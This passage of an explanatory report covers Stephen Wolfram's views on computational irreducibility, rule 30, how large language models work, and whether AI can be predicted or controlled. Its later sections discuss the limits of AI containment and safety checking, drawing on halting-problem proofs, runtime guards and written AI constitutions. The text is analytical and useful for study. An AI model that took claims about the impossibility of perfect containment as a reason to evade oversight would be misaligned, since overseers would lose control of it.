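# Stephen Wolfram on Theories of Everything: large language models, computational irreducibility and AI risk

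## Wolfram's appearances on the podcast and the idea of computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and the founder and chief executive of Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematical software Mathematica. He started college at fifteen and finished his doctorate at twenty, according to the *Oral history interview with Stephen Wolfram* (2021) at the American Institute of Physics. Since the early 1980s he has studied what very simple programs do, and most of his views on artificial intelligence come from that work. *Theories of Everything* is a podcast on physics, consciousness and AI that Curt Jaimungal hosts from Toronto. It has 500,000 subscribers, according to *Curt Jaimungal*, a short profile by the Boston broadcaster GBH.

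On the podcast, and at greater length in his essays, Wolfram treats a system such as ChatGPT as one computation among many. He thinks nobody can foresee everything an AI will do, and he worries less than many others that AI will end in catastrophe. He bases much of this on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes there is no way to find the outcome much faster than by running the process. He illustrates it with a program small enough to work by hand.

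### The appearances

Wolfram's first interview with Jaimungal, *Stephen Wolfram on Crypto, Aliens, Blackholes, Infinity, Consciousness*, runs a little over two hours and is mostly about Wolfram's project to derive physics from simple computational rules. It predates March 2023, since the podcast's notes for his lecture that month link to it. Its chapter titles cover irreducibility, alien communication and cryptocurrencies, but not AI.

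The podcast's main item on ChatGPT is that lecture, which Wolfram gave at MindFest, a conference that Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind held on 16 and 17 March 2023. The podcast posted the recording on 27 March. Burks (2023), in *World Leaders in Artificial Intelligence Gather at FAU*, describes a talk on how physics, mathematics and the limits of computation relate to the development of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The AI part takes up about nine minutes of the hour. In the chapter list from Theories of Everything, "How ChatGPT works" begins at 40:09 and "Irreducible computation and AI" at 41:41, and the next chapter returns to physics at 49:20.

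Two more conversations followed in 2024. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews* dates them to 20 February and 20 June. The first is about observers and entropy and lasts two hours and 43 minutes. The second is a three-hour debate with Donald Hoffman, who argues that consciousness is fundamental and that people perceive only a "user interface" of reality. It includes an exchange about language models.

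The latest confirmed interview dates from September 2025 and lasts two hours and eight minutes. It has circulated under several titles, including *How Simple Rules Shatter Scientific Intuition* and *Stephen Wolfram: Why the Universe Is Pure Computation*. According to the podcast's description, Wolfram connects his ideas to AI and biology. No Wolfram episode appears among the titles Theories of Everything released between mid-April and 1 June 2026.

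None of the chapter titles for the first interview, the lecture or the 2025 interview mentions existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This is weak evidence about what Wolfram said, since a two-hour conversation covers many topics that its chapter titles leave out. Still, this report has to take his case against alarm mostly from his essays and from interviews elsewhere. Irreducibility, by contrast, comes up throughout the podcast, starting with the first interview.

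### Rule 30 and rule 90

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on the current colours of nearby cells. The simplest kind has one row of black or white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for this kind, and Wolfram's favourite is rule 30.

Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Rule 30 is then:

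new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its inputs differ. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule's outputs for them, in order from 111 down to 000, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Read as a binary number, 00011110 is 30, so the rule is called Rule 30.

Start with one black cell on an endless white row, and the first rows are:

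```
row 0        1
row 1       111
row 2      11001
row 3     1101111
row 4    110010001
```

The middle cell of row 3, for example, has a 0 above it in row 2, with a 1 to the left of that 0 and a 0 to the right. The new cell is therefore 1 XOR (0 OR 0), which is 1. The middle cells form the centre column, which reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 in these five rows and 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in the next five. The rule involves no chance, so everyone who starts from one black cell gets the same column. Yet the column looks so much like a run of coin tosses that Wolfram's company used sequences from rule 30 for years as its software's source of random numbers.

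Rule 90 is almost the same program: new cell = left XOR right. From one black cell it gives 1, then 101, then 10001, then 1010101. XOR is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so each row is a row of Pascal's triangle (where every number is the sum of the two above it) with gaps between the entries, odd numbers black and even numbers white. In row *n*, the cell *x* places to the right of the centre is therefore

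$$\binom{n}{(n+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

when *n* + *x* is even, and white otherwise.

This formula is a shortcut because it determines whether the binomial coefficient is odd without calculating the coefficient itself. The coefficient is odd exactly when *n* has a 1 in every binary position where (*n* + *x*)/2 has a 1. For the cell 28 places right of centre in row 100, the two numbers are 100 (1100100 in binary) and 64 (1000000). The only 1 in the second number lines up with a 1 in the first, so the cell is black. For row one million, the check takes twenty binary digits.

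No such formula is known for rule 30. The obvious way to get the centre cell of row *n* is to fill in the rows above it, which takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or around a trillion for row one million. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram points out that rule 30 differs only slightly from the easy cases. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, centre and right cells, rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*, keeping only whether the total is odd or even. Without the *qr* term, the rule becomes rule 150, which ordinary algebra can handle completely.

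A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it step by step. In *Computation All the Way Down*, Wolfram says that someone may know all the rules of a system and still have no better way to learn what it will do than "just doing the experiment so to speak". In physics, he argues, people have instead tended to assume that with the right model and enough cleverness they could always get the answer with less work than the system itself does. Sometimes they can, as with two bodies orbiting each other. But nobody has found a general formula that does this for three bodies, and he suspects that the three-body problem is irreducible.

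Irreducibility is a claim about how much computation an answer requires, and it is easy to confuse with undecidability. A question is undecidable if no procedure is guaranteed to answer it in finite time, as with whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The millionth cell of rule 30's centre column is decidable, because anyone can compute it by running the rule for enough steps.

### Where the Rule 30 Prizes stand

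Wolfram writes that he strongly suspects rule 30 is irreducible, but nobody has proved it. In October 2019 he offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about its centre column: whether it ever settles into a repeating cycle, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes at least about *n* steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* by the independent project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

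There has been progress on the first question. The column does not repeat within its first billion cells, but a cycle could still start later. For example, Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stops changing.

In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns of rule 30 can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that one can work out a cell's left neighbour from the cell, its right neighbour and the new cell below it: left = new XOR (centre OR right). Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left, and if both repeated, every column on that side would have to repeat with them. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than any given cycle, then turns black when the edge of the growing pattern reaches it. The proof doesn't extend to a single column, which doesn't give enough information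 to work out the column to its left.

In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) settled the simplest remaining case by proving that rule 30's centre column can never become constant. If the column stayed white for ever, the right half of each row would determine the left half cell by cell, and the left half would always contain infinitely many black cells. A pattern grown from one cell never has infinitely many. A column that stayed black for ever would need a permanently white column beside it, which the same argument rules out. Jen's work had already excluded the black case, as Condrey acknowledges. The result needed proof because a centre column can stay white for ever under other rules, as it does in rule 90 when the pattern starts with one black cell on each side of a white cell. It is still unknown whether rule 30's centre column can end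 up alternating between black and white, the next simplest cycle.

The second question has strong numerical support but no proof. Wolfram counts 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the first billion. If the starting row is random, with each cell an independent fair coin toss, then every cell is equally likely to be black or white at every later step. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this as a theorem. Its proof relies on a lemma that is false as worded, which says that XOR with a fair coin gives a fair result even if the other input depends on the coin. (The XOR of a coin with itself is always 0.) The theorem is still true, because rule 30 turns fully random rows into fully random rows, in which neighbouring cells are independent. But it doesn't answer the prize question, which is about a row that starts with a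 single black cell.

The third question concerns irreducibility, and the evidence on it consists of failed attempts. Wolfram ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried to get a neural network to compute it, without success. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) develops a compact description of rule 30's diagonals but gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a centre cell.

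The most telling recent result, from *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), is partial. It covers one kind of shortcut, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of *n* one at a time, last digit first, and then gives the colour of cell *n*. For rule 30, such a machine would need at least 8,191 states. Two states are enough for the Thue–Morse sequence, whose *n*th term depends only on whether the binary form of *n* has an odd or even number of 1s.

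Thue–Morse also shows that the first two prize questions could both come out the way Wolfram expects and rule 30 might still have a quick formula. The sequence has such a formula, even though it never becomes periodic and has 0s and 1s in equal proportion. A yes to the third question would show that the work grows at least in proportion to *n*. Running the rule takes about *n*² steps, so a method between the two could still be much faster. Wolfram grants that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", and he expects that someone could get a little below *n*².

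AI has not settled any of this so far. Condrey used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for drafting, scripting and finding references, but reports deriving and checking the proofs independently of it.

None of this casts doubt on irreducibility itself, because the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut. It is still a conjecture that irreducibility is common and that it holds for particular systems people care about, including rule 30. Proofs for particular systems are rare because they must rule out every possible shortcut. Wolfram himself says that almost all the known explicit lower bounds are quite weak.

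### Computational equivalence, the ruliad and pockets of reducibility

Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common because of a broader hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Under this principle, almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Turbulent air, a brain and rule 30 would then be equally sophisticated. If a system is as sophisticated as the person or machine trying to predict it, the predictor has no general way to work out what the system will do faster than the system does it.

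Support for the principle comes from systems that turned out to be universal, meaning that with a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation a computer can. Rule 110, another of the 256, is universal, and the proof assembles the moving structures in its patterns like machine parts. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a certain very small Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) was universal, and within months someone proved that it was. He considers that strong evidence for the principle. Wolfram expects Rule 30 to be universal too, but it shows no moving structures that a similar proof could use, and nobody has proved it.

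A handful of universal systems falls short of "almost all", and "obviously simple" is so loose that a counterexample would be hard to identify. Irreducibility also does not strictly follow from equivalence, even if equivalence is true. Universality concerns what a system can compute from some starting state. As Wolfram says in the prize announcement, it implies nothing about how long a particular result from a particular start will take. The principle makes irreducibility plausible, but the case for any one system has to rest on evidence about that system.

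The ruliad, the largest object in this scheme, is Wolfram's name for the combined result of running all possible computational rules. The description of *Consciousness vs The Ruliad*, the debate with Hoffman, calls it a "computational multiverse". The definition needs no proof, but his further claim that the physical universe is what observers like us perceive from inside the ruliad is a conjecture about physics. Little in his argument about AI depends on that conjecture.

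A pocket of reducibility is a feature of an irreducible process that a shortcut can predict. Rule 30, if it is irreducible, contains clear examples. Each diagonal line of cells parallel to the pattern's right edge provably repeats with a period that is a power of 2. As a result, in the rows above, rows 2, 6, 10 and 14 have two white cells just inside the final black one, while rows 4, 12 and 20 have three. The number of white cells depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number, so anyone can work it out for row one million without running the rule.

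The left side has its own order, in stripes whose ragged boundary drifts outward at roughly a quarter of a cell per row. Wolfram measured about 0.252 over 100,000 steps, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives 0.244 for the boundary up to row 524,288, but neither measurement proves that the drift will continue. A large enough swing could in principle carry the stripes across the centre column and make it periodic. The order on the right is certain, but it does not help with the centre, because the middle cell of row *n* sits on the *n*th diagonal in from the edge and the periods grow quickly with depth. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

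## How Wolfram explains large language models

Wolfram spends only about a minute and a half of his MindFest lecture on how ChatGPT works. He had published a longer explanation a month earlier, in February 2023, as *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*. There he first explains how a large language model (LLM) works, and then why it can write decent prose at all. The second explanation is easier to dispute, because it is a claim about human language as well as about computers.

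### From text to the next token

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Counting how often words follow each other in existing text would not give good enough probabilities. Wolfram puts the number of reasonably common English words at 40,000, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, but the web and all digitised books hold only a few hundred billion words. For runs of 20 words, there are more possibilities than particles in the universe. The model therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has ever written, using a neural network, a large collection of simple units that multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and add up the results.

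The network first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2, a 2019 model small enough to run on a desktop computer, and 12,288 in GPT-3, the network behind the first ChatGPT. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "alligator" and "crocodile", get similar lists. The network then adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text.

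The network then passes these lists through attention blocks, 12 in GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. In each block, components called attention heads mix information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, so the list for a verb can reflect a noun many words back. A layer of ordinary units then transforms the result. After the last block, the network converts the final token's list into about 50,000 scores, one for each possible next token.

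Developers train the network by hiding the end of a passage, comparing the network's probabilities with the real continuation, and adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on a few hundred billion words. People then rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and developers use its predictions to adjust the weights further.

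A setting called temperature controls how the scores become probabilities. Wolfram describes it without writing out the formula, which is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.8 has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

His example is the phrase "The best thing about AI is its ability to". He lists GPT-2's five most likely next words in the book version, *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (2023). The table uses his figures as the probabilities at *T* = 1 and shows what each word's probability would be if these five were the only options.

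| Next word | GPT-2's probability | Share at *T* = 1 | Share at *T* = 0.8 | Share at *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn | 4.45% | 26.0% | 27.7% | 56.8% |
| predict | 3.50% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| make | 3.19% | 18.7% | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| understand | 3.08% | 18.0% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| do | 2.89% | 16.9% | 16.1% | 6.5% |

A temperature of 0.8 barely changes the probabilities of these words, because they start close together. It has more effect on the thousands of unlikely words. A word that was a thousand times less likely than "learn" becomes about 5,600 times less likely.

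At a temperature (*T*) of 0, the model always picks the most probable word, which works badly for GPT-2. In Wolfram's run, it soon began repeating a sentence about using AI to improve your life. He says 0.8, a value people found by trial and error, seems best for essays, but he knows of no theory that explains why.

### Why Wolfram thinks language is simpler than it looks

Wolfram did not expect this procedure to produce good essays. Since it does, he concludes that writing an essay is a "computationally shallower" problem than people had assumed, and that language must have more regular structure than anyone had written down.

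Some of that structure is ordinary grammar. But "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" is grammatical and still meaningless, so Wolfram suspects there is also a "semantic grammar", a set of rules for which kinds of concept fit together. One rule might be that objects can move. "The elephant traveled to the Moon" would follow this rule despite being false, because semantic grammar concerns what makes sense rather than what is true. He considers Aristotle's logic a small part of semantic grammar that people discovered long ago. He thinks an LLM learns much of the rest from its training text.

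Wolfram would like to write the rules out explicitly by extending Wolfram Language, his company's programming language. At the time of the essay, it could represent "two pounds of apples" but not "I bought".

The evidence for a compact semantic grammar is thin. Wolfram looked for one by plotting how the network's embedding moves as a sentence grows, and found no visible law ("this seems like a mess", he writes). He also points out that GPT-3 has roughly as many weights as it had words of training text, so it had not compressed language much. He thinks a far more compact description exists, but the network's success doesn't show that, because a shallow task, one that takes few steps, may still have no short description. Looking up a number in a telephone directory takes one step, for example, but no short rule generates the directory.

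### Parentheses, and what a network can learn

To see how a network learns syntax, Wolfram trained small transformers (networks with attention blocks) on a language made of balanced opening and closing parentheses plus an end marker. Parentheses balance if a running count that starts at 0, rises by 1 for each opening parenthesis and falls by 1 for each closing one never goes below 0 and ends at 0.

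A network with one attention block did not learn much. With two blocks and about 400,000 weights, training settled down after some ten million examples, but the network still made mistakes. After one balanced sequence, it gave a 15% probability to another closing parenthesis, which can never be right at that point. When Wolfram gave it longer and longer runs of opening parentheses to complete, it succeeded only up to a certain length. He considers this typical, arguing that networks can do what a person solves at a glance but tend to be "too computationally shallow" for tasks that call for an algorithm. English is easier for them because nearby words give so many hints.

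The experiment shows that the network counts unreliably, but lack of depth is probably not the reason. A closing parenthesis is forbidden only when no parentheses are open. A single attention head could detect this by giving every earlier token equal weight and averaging +1 for each opening parenthesis and −1 for each closing one, since the average is 0 exactly when the sequence balances. So one block should be enough in principle, at least until the sequences get so long that rounding errors hide the difference between 0 and a very small average. Training didn't produce those weights. Balanced parentheses also have an easy shortcut, so the failure isn't evidence about computational irreducibility.

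Wolfram's more general argument is that learning compresses data by exploiting regularities, and a computationally irreducible process, which has no shortcut to its outcome, has too few regularities to exploit. He sees a trade-off between how fully a system uses its computational power and how easily it can be trained. A network could memorise particular results, such as the first thousand cells of rule 30's centre column, but that would not help it predict the next thousand.

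He tried something close to this in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, and had it predict the bottom half of each picture from the top half. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly. Once a prediction went slightly wrong, the rest got worse. He answers "firmly no" to the question of whether AI will eventually solve all of science.

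One small network is weak evidence about what larger ones can do, and Wolfram concedes that longer training might have brought further jumps. The general argument is stronger, but it applies equally to human scientists, because nobody can predict the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps. Wolfram does expect AI to help find pockets of reducibility. In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM March 6 2026 Transcript* (2026), he said that machine learning can already pick out features of data that humans had missed.

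### Rocks and bricks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram gave a more detailed account of what training does. He replaced the neural network with a system simple enough to draw, which he calls a rule array. It works like a cellular automaton, except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. Training chooses between them by switching the rule at one random place, running the array, keeping the switch unless it makes the result worse, and repeating.

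In one task, this crude method found many arrays in which the pattern from a single black cell survived for exactly 50 steps and then died out. A run on a 30-step version took 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Another array learned to compute a simple numerical function after 50,000 mutations. Always making the single best change did much worse on that function, because the search almost always got stuck.

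The arrays that training finds are hard to make sense of. For the 50-step task there is a tidy solution, with the second rule at one well-chosen place, but random mutation normally misses it. Wolfram also built arrays by hand for the update rules of rule 30 and rule 110. One can follow how they work, but they are considerably larger than the ones that training found. (Learning rule 30's update rule means learning eight outputs, which is easy. The hard part is predicting the pattern after many steps.)

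Wolfram compares training to building a wall by fitting together rocks found lying around as well as possible, rather than making bricks of a known shape. The rocks, he argues, are pieces of complicated computation that nobody designed. He told the podcast Intelligent Machines that machine learning is great for getting something 80% right but usually the wrong choice for getting it 100% right, according to TWiT's *Stephen Wolfram on the Future of Machine Learning*.

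The method came from a model of biological evolution, in which Wolfram mutated the rule of a three-colour cellular automaton until its pattern lasted exactly 40 steps. He discussed the connection on Theories of Everything in September 2025. According to the podcast's description, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he links evolution and modern AI through "coarse fitness" and assembled "lumps" of computation. Coarse fitness presumably means a goal loose enough that many different programs can meet it, just as many arrays can last for 50 steps. Wolfram has used the term "lumps" since at least 2024, when he described machine learning as putting together "lumps of irreducible computation" (quoted in New Savanna, 2024). Natural 20's *Stephen Wolfram told me the universe's source code* reports the same comparison from another interview.

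The rule arrays show that a system can learn without continuous weights or calculus, and without developing a mechanism that people can understand. It is less clear how much of this applies to LLMs. Wolfram expects that the trained arrays use irreducible computation, but he hasn't proved it, and a large network trained on human text may have more understandable structure than a small grid trained to die out after a set number of steps. His closest model to an LLM, a minimal transformer trained by random mutation, continued a sine wave well past its training data but failed on a more complicated curve.

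### The exchange with Hoffman

If training only fits together what it finds, one could object that an LLM gives back only what went into it. Donald Hoffman said something like this in the June 2024 debate on Theories of Everything. In a reply quoted in *When Stephen Wolfram Debated Donald Hoffman* (Murphy, 2026), Wolfram complained that Hoffman had "rather dismissively" said that "my friends the LLMs" merely regurgitate, while claiming that people do not. He asked for a definition of consciousness concrete enough to apply to an LLM, and accepted that the LLM might not meet it. Hoffman answered that he owed Wolfram a mathematically precise theory and was working on it.

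Hoffman also holds that consciousness cannot logically arise from unconscious ingredients. Wolfram said that in 1980 he would not have known whether to agree, but that his computer experiments from 1981 on showed he had badly underestimated what simple rules can produce.

Wolfram's defence of LLMs was modest. He argued only that Hoffman had no test that separates them from people, not that they are conscious. His figures from 2023 are evidence against literal regurgitation, because most 20-word sequences have never appeared anywhere for a model to copy. But Wolfram told Intelligent Machines that a sequence of random numbers is also original throughout, and that the question is whether it "aligns with anything you care about" (TWiT quotes him with slightly different wording). In 2023 he had sounded rather like Hoffman when he wrote that ChatGPT without outside tools is "merely" drawing on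 the "statistics of conventional wisdom".

### Are LLMs computationally shallow?

By Wolfram's count, the longest path through GPT-3 has about 400 layers. Nothing loops back during a single pass, so the network can apply only that many layers in sequence to produce each token, however hard the question is.

But the model then takes the token it just produced as input to the next pass. If it writes out 1,000 tokens of working, it can run up to 400,000 layers of computation in sequence. Wolfram mentioned this "outer loop" in 2023 but gave it little weight, and he predicted that giving an LLM the rules of a deep computation "just won't work". Since then, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes heavy use of the loop.

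A language model with 400 layers has too few to work through rule 30 row by row and find the centre cell of row 1,000 in a single pass. It can find the cell by writing out every row, but that means writing about a million cells, and if it gets one in a million wrong on average, the chance of no mistakes is about 37%. A model with access to a computer can write a few lines of code and have the answer in under a second. Both methods still carry out the steps, so rule 30 remains irreducible, but they let a model compute things it cannot compute in a single pass.

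In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram said that LLMs, like humans, don't manage to run code "in their brains" and have to call an outside system. This is fair for long programs. He also said that his company's technology is the best thing to call, "by a rather large margin", but he has a commercial interest in saying so, since Wolfram Research sells computation tools for use with LLMs. The case for giving LLMs tools doesn't depend on his company's being the best, since any programming language could run rule 30.

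He also said that the tasks LLMs can do are basically ones humans can do immediately, such as telling a cat from a dog. That no longer fits what AI systems do in mathematics. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, early that month. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about data. It means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

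Wolfram's account can accommodate this. The system had days to work, far longer than one pass takes, and a proof is a kind of shortcut, since a finite argument settles infinitely many cases. He could say that the AI found a pocket of reducibility. But he could say the same of any theorem an AI proves, so such successes hardly test his view of irreducibility. A fast method for computing rule 30's centre column would test it, because he has said he expects that none exists.

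In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM April 3 2026 Transcript* (April 2026), Wolfram raised a different problem, that a computer's proof can be correct but explain nothing. He described a proof of about 100 steps that he and others had tried and failed for years to understand. By contrast, human experts have gone through the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) by Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after.

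Aaronson adds that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Because a checker like this rejects bad proofs, it largely removes the problem of a network that is only 80% right. Wolfram has long recommended much the same division of labour, with an LLM handling language and a separate system, his own, doing the exact computation.

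## Why Wolfram says AI cannot be fully predicted or controlled

A program like Lean can check proofs because mathematicians have defined exactly what counts as a correct one. Wolfram thinks nobody can build a similar program to certify in advance that an AI will never do anything bad. He argued this in his essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (March 2023), published the same month as his MindFest lecture, and repeated it in two interviews outside Theories of Everything.

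### The argument

1. A capable AI carries out sophisticated computation.
2. Sophisticated computation is generally irreducible, so nobody can find out what the AI will do much faster than by running it.
3. There is therefore no general shortcut for showing that the AI will never do a given bad thing.
4. People can constrain the AI until they can predict it, and lose much of its usefulness, or they can let it use its full abilities and accept some surprises.

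At the All-In Summit in 2023, Wolfram said that constraining AI means "we don't let our AIs really do what they can do". In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he said that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much".

The first premise was doubtful for the AI of the time, since Wolfram considered ChatGPT's computation shallow. It fits current systems better, because they reason at length and run code. Wolfram also points out that an AI's environment may be irreducible even if the AI is not. For example, a share-trading program may be easy to understand, but nobody can foresee everything the market will do in response.

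Wolfram's argument from irreducibility rules out a general method for guaranteeing that an AI won't do something bad, one that works for every AI and every bad thing. It leaves open a proof that a particular AI will never do a particular thing, because Wolfram accepts that some features of a process can be provable even if the process as a whole is irreducible. The repeating diagonals in rule 30 are an example.

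Wolfram also overstates the trade-off between constraint and capability. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but it never makes an illegal one, because it chooses only from a list of legal moves. This constraint limits the program's moves but not its calculations, so the program plays just as well. Constraining AI in general is harder because "harm", unlike "legal move", has no exact definition.

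### Bugs in very small programs

Wolfram develops the argument in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), using programs small enough to study completely. The essay is mostly about ordinary software, with a short passage on neural networks.

One of his examples is a tiny Turing machine that seems to add 1 to any number. It does this for inputs 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. A slightly larger machine is correct through 62, then turns 63 into 72. Another gives normal-looking outputs until input 151, which sends it into an endless loop. Wolfram says such surprises turn up constantly in his work, sometimes only after billions or trillions of cases.

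A guarantee is sometimes possible. He generated formal proofs that several machines add 1 to every input. He says that looking for a proof has no fundamental advantage over running the program, since either can take unlimited effort. But a finite proof can establish that a program is correct for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of running it can do.

His most interesting example is a cellular automaton that starts with a block of cells and ends with a block twice as long. It produces a complicated pattern along the way, and the number of steps it takes seems to vary randomly. But the boundary of the pattern can only stay where it is or move left, so the pattern can't spread. A further argument about the cells inside shows that the pattern must eventually settle down, so the automaton always gives the right answer. Wolfram found no failures in a similar automaton for blocks of up to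 100,000 cells, but he has no proof that it always works.

The automaton with the proof is good evidence that a system can be both constrained and capable, since its behaviour is complicated and its result is guaranteed. Wolfram argues that running a program would be pointless if one could completely foresee its behaviour. That may be true, but safety doesn't require predicting everything a program will do. For example, someone who has proved that a program sorts lists correctly still has to run it to get a sorted list.

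He is more pessimistic about neural networks, which he compares to trained wild animals. He thinks training almost never produces an understandable mechanism. If he is right, there will rarely be anything like the automaton's boundary to base a proof on. But his claim about training is a conjecture, and the essay's experiments are on Turing machines and cellular automata, not trained networks.

### Written principles for AIs

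Even without a guarantee, people can tell AIs how to behave. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), Wolfram imagines sending an AI to get cookies from a store. The instruction doesn't specify whether the AI may steal them, so the AI needs a code of conduct to cover what the instruction leaves out. He calls such a code an AI constitution.

Wolfram wants people to write the rules mainly in a precise computer language, an extension of his company's own, so that they can simulate what the rules imply in different situations. By 2023 he expected some terms to remain fuzzy, with neural networks working out their meaning from examples.

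Wolfram doesn't propose a definitive list of principles because he thinks there is no right one. He expects different groups to adopt different constitutions. In the Reason interview, he described a thought experiment called "promptocracy", in which everyone writes a short essay about how they want the world to be, and an AI uses all the essays to answer each question of government.

Wolfram doesn't think a constitution can guarantee good behaviour either, and he compares the problem to Gödel's theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms people could write down for arithmetic leaves some questions about whole numbers unanswered. Wolfram expects ethical principles to have similar gaps. In practice, a default rule could deal with these. For example, an AI could ask a person if it can't establish within an hour that an action is allowed. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent such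 a rule from always giving an answer, though the answer might be poor.

The consequences of the rules are harder to foresee. Legislatures and courts deal with unexpected cases by amending laws and setting precedents, but Wolfram warns that there would be no room for such patches if AIs ran everything by themselves. Whether there is room depends on how people set up the system. In 2016 he discussed amendment clauses himself, and asked what would happen if precise laws for AIs were fixed permanently around 2020. People have a strong reason to keep the power to change a constitution if nobody can foresee its consequences.

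### What the halting problem does and doesn't rule out

Irreducibility and undecidability limit safety checks in different ways, though Wolfram often treats them as aspects of the same thing. Irreducibility means that finding an answer takes a lot of computation, while undecidability means that no method gets every case right, however much computing power is available.

The classic undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program *H* always answered it correctly. One could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *D* loops forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. When *D* is given its own text, it stops exactly when *H* outputs that it won't, so *H* cannot exist.

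A perfect checker for bad behaviour cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether the program ever does some bad thing *X*, we could use it to find out whether program *T* stops on input *I*. We would write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does *X*. The new program does *X* exactly when *T* stops, so the checker's answer would tell us whether *T* stops.

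In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this proof to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. In their version, *X* is harming humans. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can decide in every case whether to let it act. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling, but they think a superintelligence would be too general to verify this way.

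The proof is sound, but it depends on a strict definition of containment, under which the controller must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. One can build a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless. Such a checker would also reject some harmless programs, so its users would lose some capability, though the theorem does not establish how much.

The controller in the proof also has to decide before the program starts. A guard could instead let the program run and block the harmful operation when the program reaches it. This would contain the program in the proof even if nobody knew whether *T* stops. Real harmful actions are harder to block because they aren't labelled as harmful, and an action that looks harmless may do its damage later.

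The theorem also doesn't settle the case of a single AI with limits on its inputs and running time. Suppose the AI accepts at most ten tokens, has its random choices fixed, and must stop after an hour. It then has a finite number of possible runs, and in principle someone could carry out all of them and look for the bad behaviour. Fixing the AI without limiting its inputs and time wouldn't be enough, because a single program that can run any other program is still subject to the halting problem. With the limits in place, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check so many runs, which is closer to Wolfram's concern than to undecidability.

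### Are coarse predictions enough?

The main objection to Wolfram's argument is that safety may not require detailed predictions. Nobody can forecast the weather in Toronto on a particular day next year, but July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a developer may not need to know what an AI will write, as long as they can rule out some broad kinds of behaviour.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for predictions of this kind in all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, simplified what they recorded about each block, and searched for a new rule that would predict the simplified pattern. If *A* is one step of the original rule, *B* one step of the new rule and *C* the simplification, the condition is

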